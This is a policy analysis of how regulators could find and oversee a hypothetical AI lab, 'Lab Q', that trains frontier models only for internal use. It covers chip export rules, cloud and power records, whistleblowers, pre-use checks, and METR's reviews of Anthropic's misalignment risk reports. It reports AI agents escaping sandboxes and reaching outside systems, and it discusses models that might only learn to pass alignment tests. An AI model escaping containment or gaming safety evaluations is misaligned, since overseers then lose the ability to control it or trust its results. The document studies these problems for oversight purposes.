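The department has since made a narrower rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had held that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the chip restrictions in this way.

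According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

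In practice, the rule makes a chip exporter find out whom the data centre serves, and makes the data centre find out who owns its customers. This could fail if a customer hides its parent company behind a subsidiary or reseller, because the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows. But export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so an exporter cannot safely avoid asking.

The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, a measure of how much computing a set of chips can do:

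total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

A chip like Lab Q's performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 16,000. The threshold is 12 million, which is equal to

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips.

With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the number of bits halves, so multiplying the two gives the same result. This avoids the ambiguity in Biden's rule for computing clusters.

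The 750-chip threshold is very low compared with those for frontier models. At Lab Q's utilisation, that many chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Lab Q has 50,000 chips, 67 times the threshold. The hypothetical 30-person lab with an unusually efficient method has 5,000, almost seven times the threshold, although it falls below every compute threshold for training or research. A domestic reporting rule based on rented chips could therefore reveal a lab that those thresholds miss. It would also list many ordinary businesses, and the regulator would still have to work out which companies on the list were building frontier models.

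But the November rule doesn't apply to Lab Q, because Lab Q is Californian. Its cloud company could rent it ten times as many chips without telling the government. Applicants for chip licences under the rule also need not disclose anything about a training run.

Export law already includes something closer to a list of users. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes conditions that the Bureau set in January 2026 for sales of one type of Nvidia chip. The exporter must describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and list the intended cloud users in China and several other countries. Congress could ask American cloud companies to compile a similar list of their largest domestic customers from billing records.

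### Chip sales and electricity

Chip makers could also report their large buyers. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and a customer who orders 50,000 of them is hard to overlook. The sale happens before training can begin, so the regulator could learn of it months in advance.

Sellers already keep some of the necessary records. To export chips under the January conditions, a company has to show that the total performance of its exports will be at most half that of the chips it ships to American customers for use in the United States. ArentFox Schiff describes this as a comparison of totals, so the government wouldn't learn from it who the American customers are.

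A regulator could learn more from chip sales abroad than from domestic ones. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster note an exception for qualifying buyers and users with American headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. If Lab Q bought chips for a data centre in Malaysia, the exporter would have to get a licence or report the sale. The seller would not have to tell anyone about the same chips going to Ohio.

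Sales records would not identify Lab Q, because it rents its chips from a cloud company. They would show only that the cloud company bought a very large number of chips, as cloud companies do all the time. Even when a developer buys its own chips, the chip maker may sell them to a server manufacturer first, so the rule would have to track each chip to its final buyer.

A data centre is also hard to hide from its electricity supplier. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, Lab Q's chips need

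50,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 70 megawatts,

about as much as nearly 60,000 average American homes. A new connection of that size takes planning, so the supplier may know about the site a year or more before training starts. The EU already collects some of this information. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have to report their energy use every year.

A data centre that draws 70 megawatts could be training a frontier model, recommending videos or doing both for different tenants. Electricity records identify the building and its operator, but the operator may be the only one who knows which customer is using the power. The records are useful mainly for checking other reports. If the large customers declared by cloud companies accounted for only half of a site's consumption, a regulator could ask about the rest.

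### Investor filings and company accounts

The first sign of a secretive lab is often an investment in it. Many American start-ups file a Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of first selling shares in a private funding round. The form names the directors and gives the amount raised, but a company can sometimes use an exemption that requires no filing. An investor who buys voting shares worth billions usually has to notify the federal competition authorities before the purchase, though small passive stakes are exempt. The authorities must by law keep these notices confidential, so an AI regulator might never see them.

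The U.S. Treasury Department's proposed *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would require Americans to report certain deals with foreign persons who work on particular technologies, and would ban some deals. The proposal was open for comment until 7 December 2026. Like the know-your-customer rules for chips, it wouldn't cover an American who invested in Lab Q.

Company accounts would help a regulator apply a spending test, but private companies in the United States do not generally have to publish them. The tax authorities may see Lab Q's research spending, but federal law generally forbids them to share tax returns with other agencies for this purpose. A law with a spending threshold would therefore need its own reporting duty. For example, if every company that spent more than $500 million a year on AI research had to report its figures, the regulator would learn about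 Lab Q well before its spending passed $1 billion and a stricter rule applied.

Neither funding nor spending proves that a model exists, as the case of Safe Superintelligence shows.

### Whistleblowers

None of these outsiders can reliably tell how Lab Q's staff use the model, but an employee can. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. They warn that an insider has to recognise a problem, understand why a regulator would care and accept a risk to their career, even with legal protection.

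SB 53's special protection covers perhaps three or four people at Lab Q, and only if they report a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 itself. An employee who revealed only that Lab Q had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the basic fact a regulator lacks, would be reporting neither, because SB 53 allows Lab Q to train such a model without disclosing it. The law therefore doesn't clearly protect that employee, who might also breach a confidentiality agreement.

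Staff at the cloud company can see the chips at work, but SB 53's special whistleblower protections don't cover them either, because those are for the developer's own employees. Kwon and Casper note that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules comparable to California's. SB 53 also requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, but the reports go to the company, so the channel alone would not alert the state.

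Requiring all frontier developers to register would make it much easier for a regulator to find one that publishes nothing. Training a frontier model without registering would then be illegal, so California's general whistleblower law would protect any of Lab Q's 80 staff who reported it, whatever their jobs.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group: contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as current employees. Since August 2026 it has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. People who report generally need only reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and falls within the directive's scope. A researcher in Lab Q's imagined Paris office could therefore report a suspected breach without first settling whether the Act's duties on models apply there, which is disputed.

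### Lab Q's 116 days of training

A regulator would usually learn of Lab Q first from investor filings, perhaps years before the lab trained a model. The table compares what each source reveals under current US law with what it could reveal if lawmakers extended it to domestic developers without revenue.

| Source | What it reveals about Lab Q now | Earliest useful date under a broader rule | What would remain unknown |
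|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nothing | First day of training | The models and their uses, unless the form asks |
| Cloud company | Nothing | When Lab Q reserves the chips | What the model can do and what staff use it for |
| Chip seller | Only the cloud company's purchase | Months before training | Who rents the chips |
| Electricity supplier | Only the data centre's demand | A year or more before training | Who rents the chips, and for what |
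| Investors | Often the company and the amount raised | Years before training | Whether Lab Q has trained a model |
| Whistleblower | Possibly the model and its use | Any day | Whatever the employee doesn't know |

Suppose a cloud company had to report every American customer with more than 5,000 chips when it signed the customer's contract. The regulator would learn Lab Q's name and the size of its cluster before training began. Suppose the cloud company also had to report the training run within 15 days of its start. When that report arrived, training would have used at most about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 13 percent of the total, and the regulator would have at least 101 days to ask questions before training ended.

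On day 116 the cloud company might notice that the pattern of work had changed. It would probably not know whether the chips were now running the finished model for research, testing it or training something smaller. But because Lab Q has no customers, the regulator could reasonably suspect heavy internal use if the cluster stayed busy for months after training ended, and could ask about it. An employee could answer immediately, and might also know that staff had started using an early version on day 80.

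### If Lab Q owned its chips or used several cloud companies

A lab that bought its own 50,000 chips would be easier to find before training but harder to monitor afterwards. It would make a $1.5 billion purchase in its own name and need a site and an electricity contract, so the chip seller and the electricity supplier could both identify it. But no cloud company would be measuring how it used the chips, so the regulator would have little besides electricity use to show when one training run ended and another began. Biden's order dealt with this partly by requiring the owners of very large clusters to report them directly.

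Companies also rent from several cloud providers for ordinary reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips. If Lab Q rented 10,000 chips from each of five providers, each provider could see only a fifth of the lab's computing. If the lab used all five shares to train the model, the total would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but each provider would supply only 4 × 10^25 and none would see a run above 10^26. A duty to report large training runs could therefore fail even if all five providers were honest.

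A duty to report large customers would work better, because each of the five contracts would be well above 5,000 chips. Each report would need to identify the customer's ultimate owner so that the regulator could recognise that all five were about the same customer. The November rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which are sites that share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster discuss this mainly as a question for operators with several sites, and it is less clear how the rule would treat separate companies that share a customer.

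The trading firm would be hardest to find under either arrangement. It needs no outside investors, and it has long bought chips and electricity for its ordinary business. Sales and power records would show a financial company with a large data centre, which is not unusual. Unless the firm registered or an employee came forward, a regulator might not realise that it was an AI developer.

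## What would a developer have to do if there is no release to check?

A release gives a regulator a deadline for a developer's safety tests. For a lab that never releases anything, a law would have to tie its deadlines to other events, such as the start of a large training run, the first serious use of a model by staff, or a later change in what the model can do or reach. Laws and voluntary codes already include checks at nearly all these points, but mostly for companies with large revenue or with products in Europe. Most of these checks also rely on documents that a company writes about itself, and outside reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026 suggest that such documents do not provide enough evidence that a model is safe.

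### Checks that could replace a release

| Checkpoint | What the developer submits | Who reads it | What the reader could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a large training run | Planned compute, security plan, planned tests | A government AI office | Nothing, unless the law also requires a licence to train |
| Checks at set points in training | Test results for unfinished versions | The developer, and an office or outside testers if the law says so | Further training |
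| Assessment or approval before internal use | Test results, safeguards, intended tasks and access | An office or an outside evaluator | The first use, if the law requires approval |
| Regular reports | How staff use the models and what risks the company sees | An office, in confidence | Nothing directly, but a report can start an investigation |
| Assessment after a change | What changed, with the relevant tests repeated | The same office or evaluator | The new tool or access, while other work continues |

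A developer could test its model during training each time the compute used doubles, since models tend to improve with each doubling. Lab Q might test at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 5 × 10^25, 10^26 and 2 × 10^26, which its cluster would reach on days 14, 29, 58 and 116. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a regulator could order a pause without destroying any work. At 2 dollars per chip per hour, each day of pause would cost Lab Q 2.4 million dollars in rent if the chips stood idle.

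The closest substitute for a check at release is a check before internal use. California already requires something like it from large developers. A company's safety framework must describe the assessments and safeguards it has in place before it uses a model extensively in-house, and explain why it considers them adequate (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The state does not have to approve that explanation.

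*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next step. A duty only to submit an assessment gives the regulator no such veto, so a developer could satisfy it with a few vague pages. Carpenter and Ezell argue that tests and a veto strengthen each other. The regulator usually wants more proof than the company would, so the company tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods.

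### When testing turns into use

A developer can check a model before internal use only if that use has a clear start date, and it may not have one. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can gradually go from an experiment to a daily tool as staff give it more tasks and permissions. If Lab Q's engineers try an unfinished version on day 80 of training and find it helpful, they may be relying on it by day 90 without anyone having decided to deploy it.

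Kwon and Casper suggest defining use by what the model does. A duty could begin when the company relies on the model's work, when the model can reach sensitive systems, or when it runs with reduced safeguards. These conditions describe the danger well, but the regulator would depend on the company to report them. They also suggest limiting the total compute a company uses to run the model, which is easier to verify.

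Such a limit could define "extensively", which SB 53 leaves undefined. Suppose the limit were 10^23 operations, and Lab Q's model used about 10^12 operations per token. Two engineers who each ran ten agents around the clock, at 50 tokens per second per agent, would need more than three years to reach the limit. Lab Q's whole cluster would reach it in under six hours. The limit would therefore clearly separate a small trial from heavy use. But it is a poor guide to what an agent can access, and a single agent with internet access can do damage long before the limit, so a law would also need a rule about access.

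### Models that change every day

Even a careful assessment goes out of date as the model changes. Customers give a company a reason to keep its product stable, because an update can break the software they have built around it. That reason doesn't apply to a model that only staff use. The company can train it further on its own code, connect it to other models and split it into several versions that then develop separately.

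Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with an example in which a company assesses a model in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune the model daily, connect it to new tools and change how they work with it. By March its abilities may be substantially different. If the company considered each change too small to matter, it has had no duty to disclose anything, and it sends only a summary when the next quarterly report is due.

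The arithmetic shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a company ignores any change that improves its model's score on a test of long tasks by less than 1 percent. Staff make one change each working day, and each raises the score by half a percent. After 40 working days the score has grown by a factor of

1.005^40 ≈ 1.22.

The model scores 22 percent higher, and the company has recorded no material changes. A better rule would compare the current model with the version the company last assessed. With a limit of 10 percent, the twentieth change would require a new assessment.

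Companies currently decide for themselves which changes to a model are material. California and New York require large developers to describe how they determine that a model is "substantially modified" enough to require new disclosures, but the developers write and apply those criteria. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by naming relevant events, such as access to additional tools or an increase in the compute used to run the model. But a signatory has to update its Model Report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its earlier case for safety. This requirement doesn't cover a model that never goes on the market, because such a model has no Model Report.

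American nuclear plants follow a compromise that would suit AI fairly well. Before changing its equipment or procedures, an operator has to check the change against eight criteria that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote, such as whether it would make an accident more than minimally more likely. If the change meets any of the criteria, the operator needs the Commission's permission. If it meets none, the operator can go ahead without asking, but has to write down why and keep the record for inspectors. The company makes the first judgement, but the regulator sets the standard, and inspectors can check later whether the company judged honestly.

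For AI, the best criteria for requiring a new assessment are probably concrete events. A developer might have to reassess a model before giving it internet access, passwords to other systems or the power to start training runs, and before turning off monitoring. The incidents of 2026 support using events like these. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during tests for which the company had switched off its product safeguards, and Anthropic's models reached real companies because of an open internet connection. Neither problem would have shown up in a test score. Events also leave traces in a company's systems, so an inspector could compare them with what the company reported. However, a developer cannot report a change it has not noticed, and Anthropic did not know about its open connection.

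### What the present reports are worth

California's quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use are the most direct attempt so far to replace the release checkpoint. Brookings welcomes them as part of a "continuous feedback loop" that a single compliance check could not provide. Kwon and Casper are more sceptical, and they have the better argument when a model changes daily. The state receives a company's conclusions without the underlying test data, methods or incident logs, and neither California's law nor New York's provides an independent way to check those conclusions.

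The summaries are confidential, so only a few state officials know whether they contain anything useful. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their assessments of internally used models, but the California Assembly analysis lists the removal of that duty among the changes that narrowed the bill. Some secrecy is justified because a full account of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker.

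Critics of SB 53 mostly complain about this lack of checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The press and the Attorney General are poorly placed to notice problems with a model that outsiders never see. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law requires companies to disclose what they intend to do but not to prove that they do it.

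The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study, *Trust but Verify*, is more favorable to the law. Singer and colleagues describe a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can verify their claims. They regard SB 53 as a critical first step, mainly because it produces evidence for later policy. But they conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

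This is closer to the critics' view than it first appears. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that lies or breaks its own framework, so the state does have power to act on a false claim. It has no routine way to discover one. Carnegie's writers have thought about these details more than most, and one of them now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries. (Another has joined Anthropic.)

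A dispute over Anthropic's published Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shows how little a company may have to promise. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the Attorney General would have little to enforce, because SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own commitments, and a company can hardly violate a description of what it usually does.

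California is moving towards outside checks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two laws on auditors, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary group of state-approved auditors, and a court may treat their audit as relevant if someone later sues the company. That could appeal to Lab Q, since a negligence suit is one of the few legal risks it faces. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom also ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors who work inside companies, and kill switches. The recommendations were due on 16 November. Two days later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

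### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Nobody outside government can read the quarterly summaries, so the closest evidence of their likely quality is a longer document that Anthropic publishes voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an internal-only "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, the best model it had announced. The report has a section on the review a model undergoes before internal deployment. Although Anthropic has millions of users, the report also argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use.

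In the report, Anthropic makes four arguments about misalignment, and if one fails, the others should still hold. It argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.

METR staff assessed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. They did not have the broad access that METR later had for its study of research speed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

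Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also included some examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

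A conclusion that rests on the models' limited abilities holds only until the models improve. The reviewers learned about the weaker monitoring from material that the public never saw, so a regulator who receives only a summary could miss the same thing, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

The same pattern appears in assessments of automated research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low. In November, METR reviewed the August report and agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its safety policy's threshold for automated AI research between its previous risk report and the August one. It therefore set the threshold, revised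 it and decided whether it had been crossed, three jobs that a law would normally divide. METR may be wrong about whether the models crossed it, but it could at least check Anthropic's judgment and disagree.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Better access would not solve this problem. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has made a model safe or has only taught it to do well on the tests. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but whether those tests mean much is still a research question.

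Lab Q would be in a worse position than Anthropic on nearly every point. Anthropic argues against hidden misalignment partly from its experience with earlier models, but Lab Q has trained only one model. Reviewers can compare Anthropic's private and public versions, and its present claims with past ones. If Lab Q sent California its first summary, an official would have nothing to compare it with. If experienced reviewers could not rule out misalignment from Anthropic's long report, a short summary from a lab with no record should reassure an official very little. The lack of a record doesn't show that Lab Q's model is more dangerous.

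Periodic reviews of the whole company may suit such a lab better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot project in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the agents that they used internally between 16 February and 16 March, mainly to assess whether agents might start running outside the company's control. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that periodic company-wide reviews look much more promising for misalignment than the usual review of one model at its public launch. Such a review needs no launch date, so it could also work for Lab Q. However, the four companies volunteered and already had public reputations to protect.

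### Drug trials, reactors and modified microbes

Other industries have long had rules that apply before anything is for sale. An American company that wants to give an experimental drug to people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with the results of animal tests, details of manufacture and a plan for the trial. The company may begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold, and the FDA can also halt it later. The company must file any change to the plan that significantly affects safety before making it. Many of these drugs never reach the market, but the rules still protect the people in the trial.

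Nuclear law applies earlier still, requiring a permit before construction. Even a university reactor that sells no electricity needs a licence. At power plants, on-site inspectors can see monitoring data as it arrives.

The EU's 2009 directive on genetically modified micro-organisms is the closest model for a lab like Lab Q. It covers "contained use", which means work behind barriers that keep the organisms away from people and the environment. The duties depend on how dangerous the work is:

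- Before it first uses a building for such work, an organisation notifies the national authority.
- It assesses each project and puts it in one of four risk classes. If it is unsure, it applies the stricter protection.
- Work in the two highest classes can't begin until the authority consents in writing, which takes up to 45 days in a building already notified for such work and up to 90 days otherwise.
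- If the organisation changes the work in a way that could significantly affect the risk, it must tell the authority as soon as possible.

A university that modifies a dangerous virus out of curiosity has the same duties as a drug company.

Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that make approval work for drugs, and several of them don't hold for AI. A drug regulator reviews a molecule that stays the same, while an AI model changes and splits into versions. Drug researchers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can count how often it happens in a large group of patients. Carpenter and Ezell say the possible harms from AI are deeply uncertain. Drug trials are also hard to hide because they involve hospitals, outside scientists and patients, while Lab Q runs its tests alone.

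Two of the conditions fit better. Approval is easier in an industry with few companies, and few can afford to train frontier models. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well towards the FDA, since their profits depend on getting the next drug approved. Lab Q would have a similar reason if it needed consent from the same office before using each new model.

Some parts of these systems would transfer easily. The 30-day period limits delay without requiring the regulator to certify that anything is safe. The EU directive's rule about doubtful cases suits a technology whose dangers are hard to measure. On-site inspectors could look at logs that a company wouldn't put in a report.

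FDA-style approval would work badly for AI models for now. An official who had to certify a model as safe would have no accepted test to rely on, and might approve everything or nothing. Containment is also less dependable for AI than for microbes. Microbiologists have decades of experience with sealed cabinets and filtered air, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from virtual computers that the company had built to hold them. A regulator could still refuse consent to a lab with obvious failings, such as no monitoring or no plan for responding to the theft of a model.

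### A draft for Lab Q

The draft below assumes a state AI office with a small technical staff. Developers could proceed unless the office objects, as in drug trials, and the rule on changes is adapted from nuclear plant regulation.

| Duty on Lab Q | What the office could do | Does the duty exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice of a training run above 10^26 FLOP when it commits the chips, with a security plan | Ask questions | Not for Lab Q. The EU requires notice from providers, and a US order required it until January 2025 |
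| Test the model at four set points during training | Have outsiders repeat a test | Only as a voluntary promise in the EU's Code of Practice |
| Submit an assessment 30 days before staff use the model for real work | Object, set conditions or forbid the use | Partly. Large developers in California and New York describe how they review such use, but no office can forbid it |
| Reassess before giving the model new access or removing safeguards, and after a 10 percent gain in ability | Block the change | Partly. The EU's Code names similar events, but the company judges them |
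| Keep a log of all changes | Inspect it without warning | No |
| Report on internal use every three months, with test results | Question the figures | Partly. Large developers in California and New York send summaries |
| Admit an independent reviewer every year | Read the full review | In Illinois from 2028, for large developers |
| Report incidents, including escapes that injure nobody | Investigate | Partly. Lab Q must report incidents in California, but few harmless ones count |
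| Let any employee report a breach without retaliation | Act on the report | Partly. California's special protection covers only safety staff |

The penalties that Kwon and Casper list are fines scaled to revenue, a ban on releases until a company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe their internal models. The first two would have no effect on Lab Q. Personal liability would work, and so would a fixed daily fine or a court order to stop using the model.

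Under this draft, Lab Q would send its notice before training and test the model on days 14, 29, 58 and 116. If staff wanted to use the version from day 80, the lab would have to freeze a copy, assess it and wait until at least day 110. The finished model would arrive six days later, with 45 percent more training compute than the day-80 version, and would probably need its own assessment. Lab Q would therefore have little reason to use the early version. Staff would start using the finished model for real work about a month after training ended, or later if the final tests took long. Until then, the lab's chips could run those tests or experiments that people had designed.

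## Would regulating unreleased models do more good than harm?

Rules for unreleased models would probably do more good than harm if they covered only a few of the largest developers and mainly required notice, security and testing. Letting officials forbid internal use could prevent more accidents, but they could also abuse that power. Careful drafting can address most objections about paperwork and trade secrets, but it can do less about political misuse, companies that move away and free-speech claims in American courts.

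### The case for leaving unreleased work alone

A defender of Lab Q could point out that the company has harmed nobody and has a strong reason to guard its weights, which are nearly all it owns. If its agents damage someone's servers, the victim can sue. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might escape control, so an official who approved or refused its use would largely be guessing. The drawbacks of regulation are more certain, since researchers would lose time, secrets would leave the company, and the government would gain a say over scientific work that has not produced anything for sale.

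Self-interest does give a lab some reason to protect its model. But if thieves used Lab Q's model to attack a hospital, Lab Q would lose its secret, while the hospital and its patients would bear the rest of the damage. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. Uncertainty about measurement is a good reason not to certify models as safe, but officials can still check whether a lab monitors its agents.

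### Small labs and ordinary research

A compute threshold exempts most researchers. At the compute rental price assumed for Lab Q, 10^26 FLOP costs about 140 million dollars, far more than a university group can normally spend on one model. For Lab Q, the main burden would be staff time. If compliance took five people at 2 million dollars each, it would use less than 1 percent of the research budget but 6 percent of the 80 staff. Five people would be 0.1 percent of the staff at a company with 5,000 employees.

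But a high threshold also exempts the efficient 30-person lab. Lawmakers can't exempt every small lab and still regulate one that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

The waiting period may burden developers more than the paperwork does. If each model has to help build the next, a 30-day wait before internal use would lengthen Lab Q's 116-day cycle by about a quarter. Lab Q's researchers would see this delay as the rule's main harm, while people who think automated research is advancing faster than safety checks would see it as the main benefit, and better drafting will not settle that disagreement.

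A research exemption also needs limits, because AI research is all Lab Q does. An exemption based on purpose, like the EU's, could free Lab Q from regulation completely. An exemption based on use could cover staff who study a model in a sealed environment, and end once they rely on the model's work or connect it to the internet. The law would still need a standard for how well the environment is sealed, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from one that was supposed to be sealed.

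### Trade secrets and stolen files

Elon Musk's xAI is suing California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the company says the law compels speech and forces it to disclose trade secrets, which the Fifth Amendment protects as property. xAI says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

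AB 2013 applies to systems that the public can use, so it doesn't cover Lab Q. But a similar duty would worry Lab Q more than xAI, because Lab Q's method may be its only advantage. If Lab Q published just its training compute and a test score, rivals could work out that it had found a much more efficient method, though not what the method was.

Confidential filing would meet most of this objection, and California already keeps its summaries of internal use out of public records. It would also reduce the state's legal risk. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government can owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets, but not where a pesticide maker had knowingly submitted data under the disclosure rules in exchange for permission to sell. Lab Q is not asking for permission to sell anything, so a state that published the lab's secrets would struggle to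 use that defence.

Confidential files can still be stolen. In January 2024 hackers got into a US government system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. The agency responsible found no evidence that they had copied any of the assessments, but an office with similar files on every frontier developer would be an obvious target. The office could reduce the risk by collecting little and reading the most sensitive records at the developer's premises. The objection is strongest against the Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy request a model's weights, creating a second copy that could be stolen.

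### Political control of research

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. It prefers a voluntary plan from Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie proposal on regulating companies, and Kevin Frazier. Under this plan, labs would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, access to models with important new capabilities a few weeks before public release. Lab Q releases nothing publicly, so the plan would never apply to it.

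Events in 2026 give the warning some support. The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Tucker's *As AI models break free* (2026) reports that lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". A watchdog group sued for records of the government's frontier AI reviews, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

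But officials gained this influence without a licensing law. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal could restrain them better than leaving them to make private requests. The warning is a stronger argument against a veto than against a duty to report, since an official who can forbid a company's research has much more to bargain with. A law would limit this power, but not remove it, if it let the work proceed unless the office objected in writing and let a court review the objection.

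Some of the administration's allies want to extend disclosure. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, describes an "undisclosed-models loophole", in which controls that apply at release miss a stronger model still inside the company. The institute would require developers to disclose a system at any stage of development once it matches or exceeds their best level on the government's classified tests. Lab Q's only model is automatically its best, so the proposal would fit Lab Q well if disclosure were compulsory.

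### Moving out of reach

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, partly because it said engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that moving would not help them, because the bill also covered companies based elsewhere that did business in California. That is a good answer for a company with Californian customers, but the threat to relocate is more believable from a lab that sells nothing. Lab Q could move its 80 staff to Nevada, keep using the same rented chips, and no longer do any business in California.

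A federal law would still apply if Lab Q moved to another state. Moving abroad would be harder, because Lab Q would have to persuade its staff to go and might need export licences to take advanced chips with it. If it kept renting chips in the United States, the proposed know-your-customer rule for foreign cloud customers would apply to it for the first time. None of this would stop a determined company with investors and chips in a friendly country. Light duties give a company little reason to move abroad, but a long ban on using its own model might be reason enough.

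### Forced speech

When an American government makes a company publish information, it regulates the company's speech, and a court may have to decide whether this violates the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

| Test | When courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, which it rarely manages |
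| Intermediate scrutiny | To commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | To factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |

A federal judge refused to block AB 2013 in March 2026. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the training-data summaries it requires help people compare models on the market. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one appeals judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November.

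A broad ruling for xAI could threaten the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for one of the groups supporting California, expects California to win. Although the Knight First Amendment Institute defends free speech, its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* also supports California on the speech claim. But its argument is about information on commercial products and services, so it gives less support for regulating a lab that has none.

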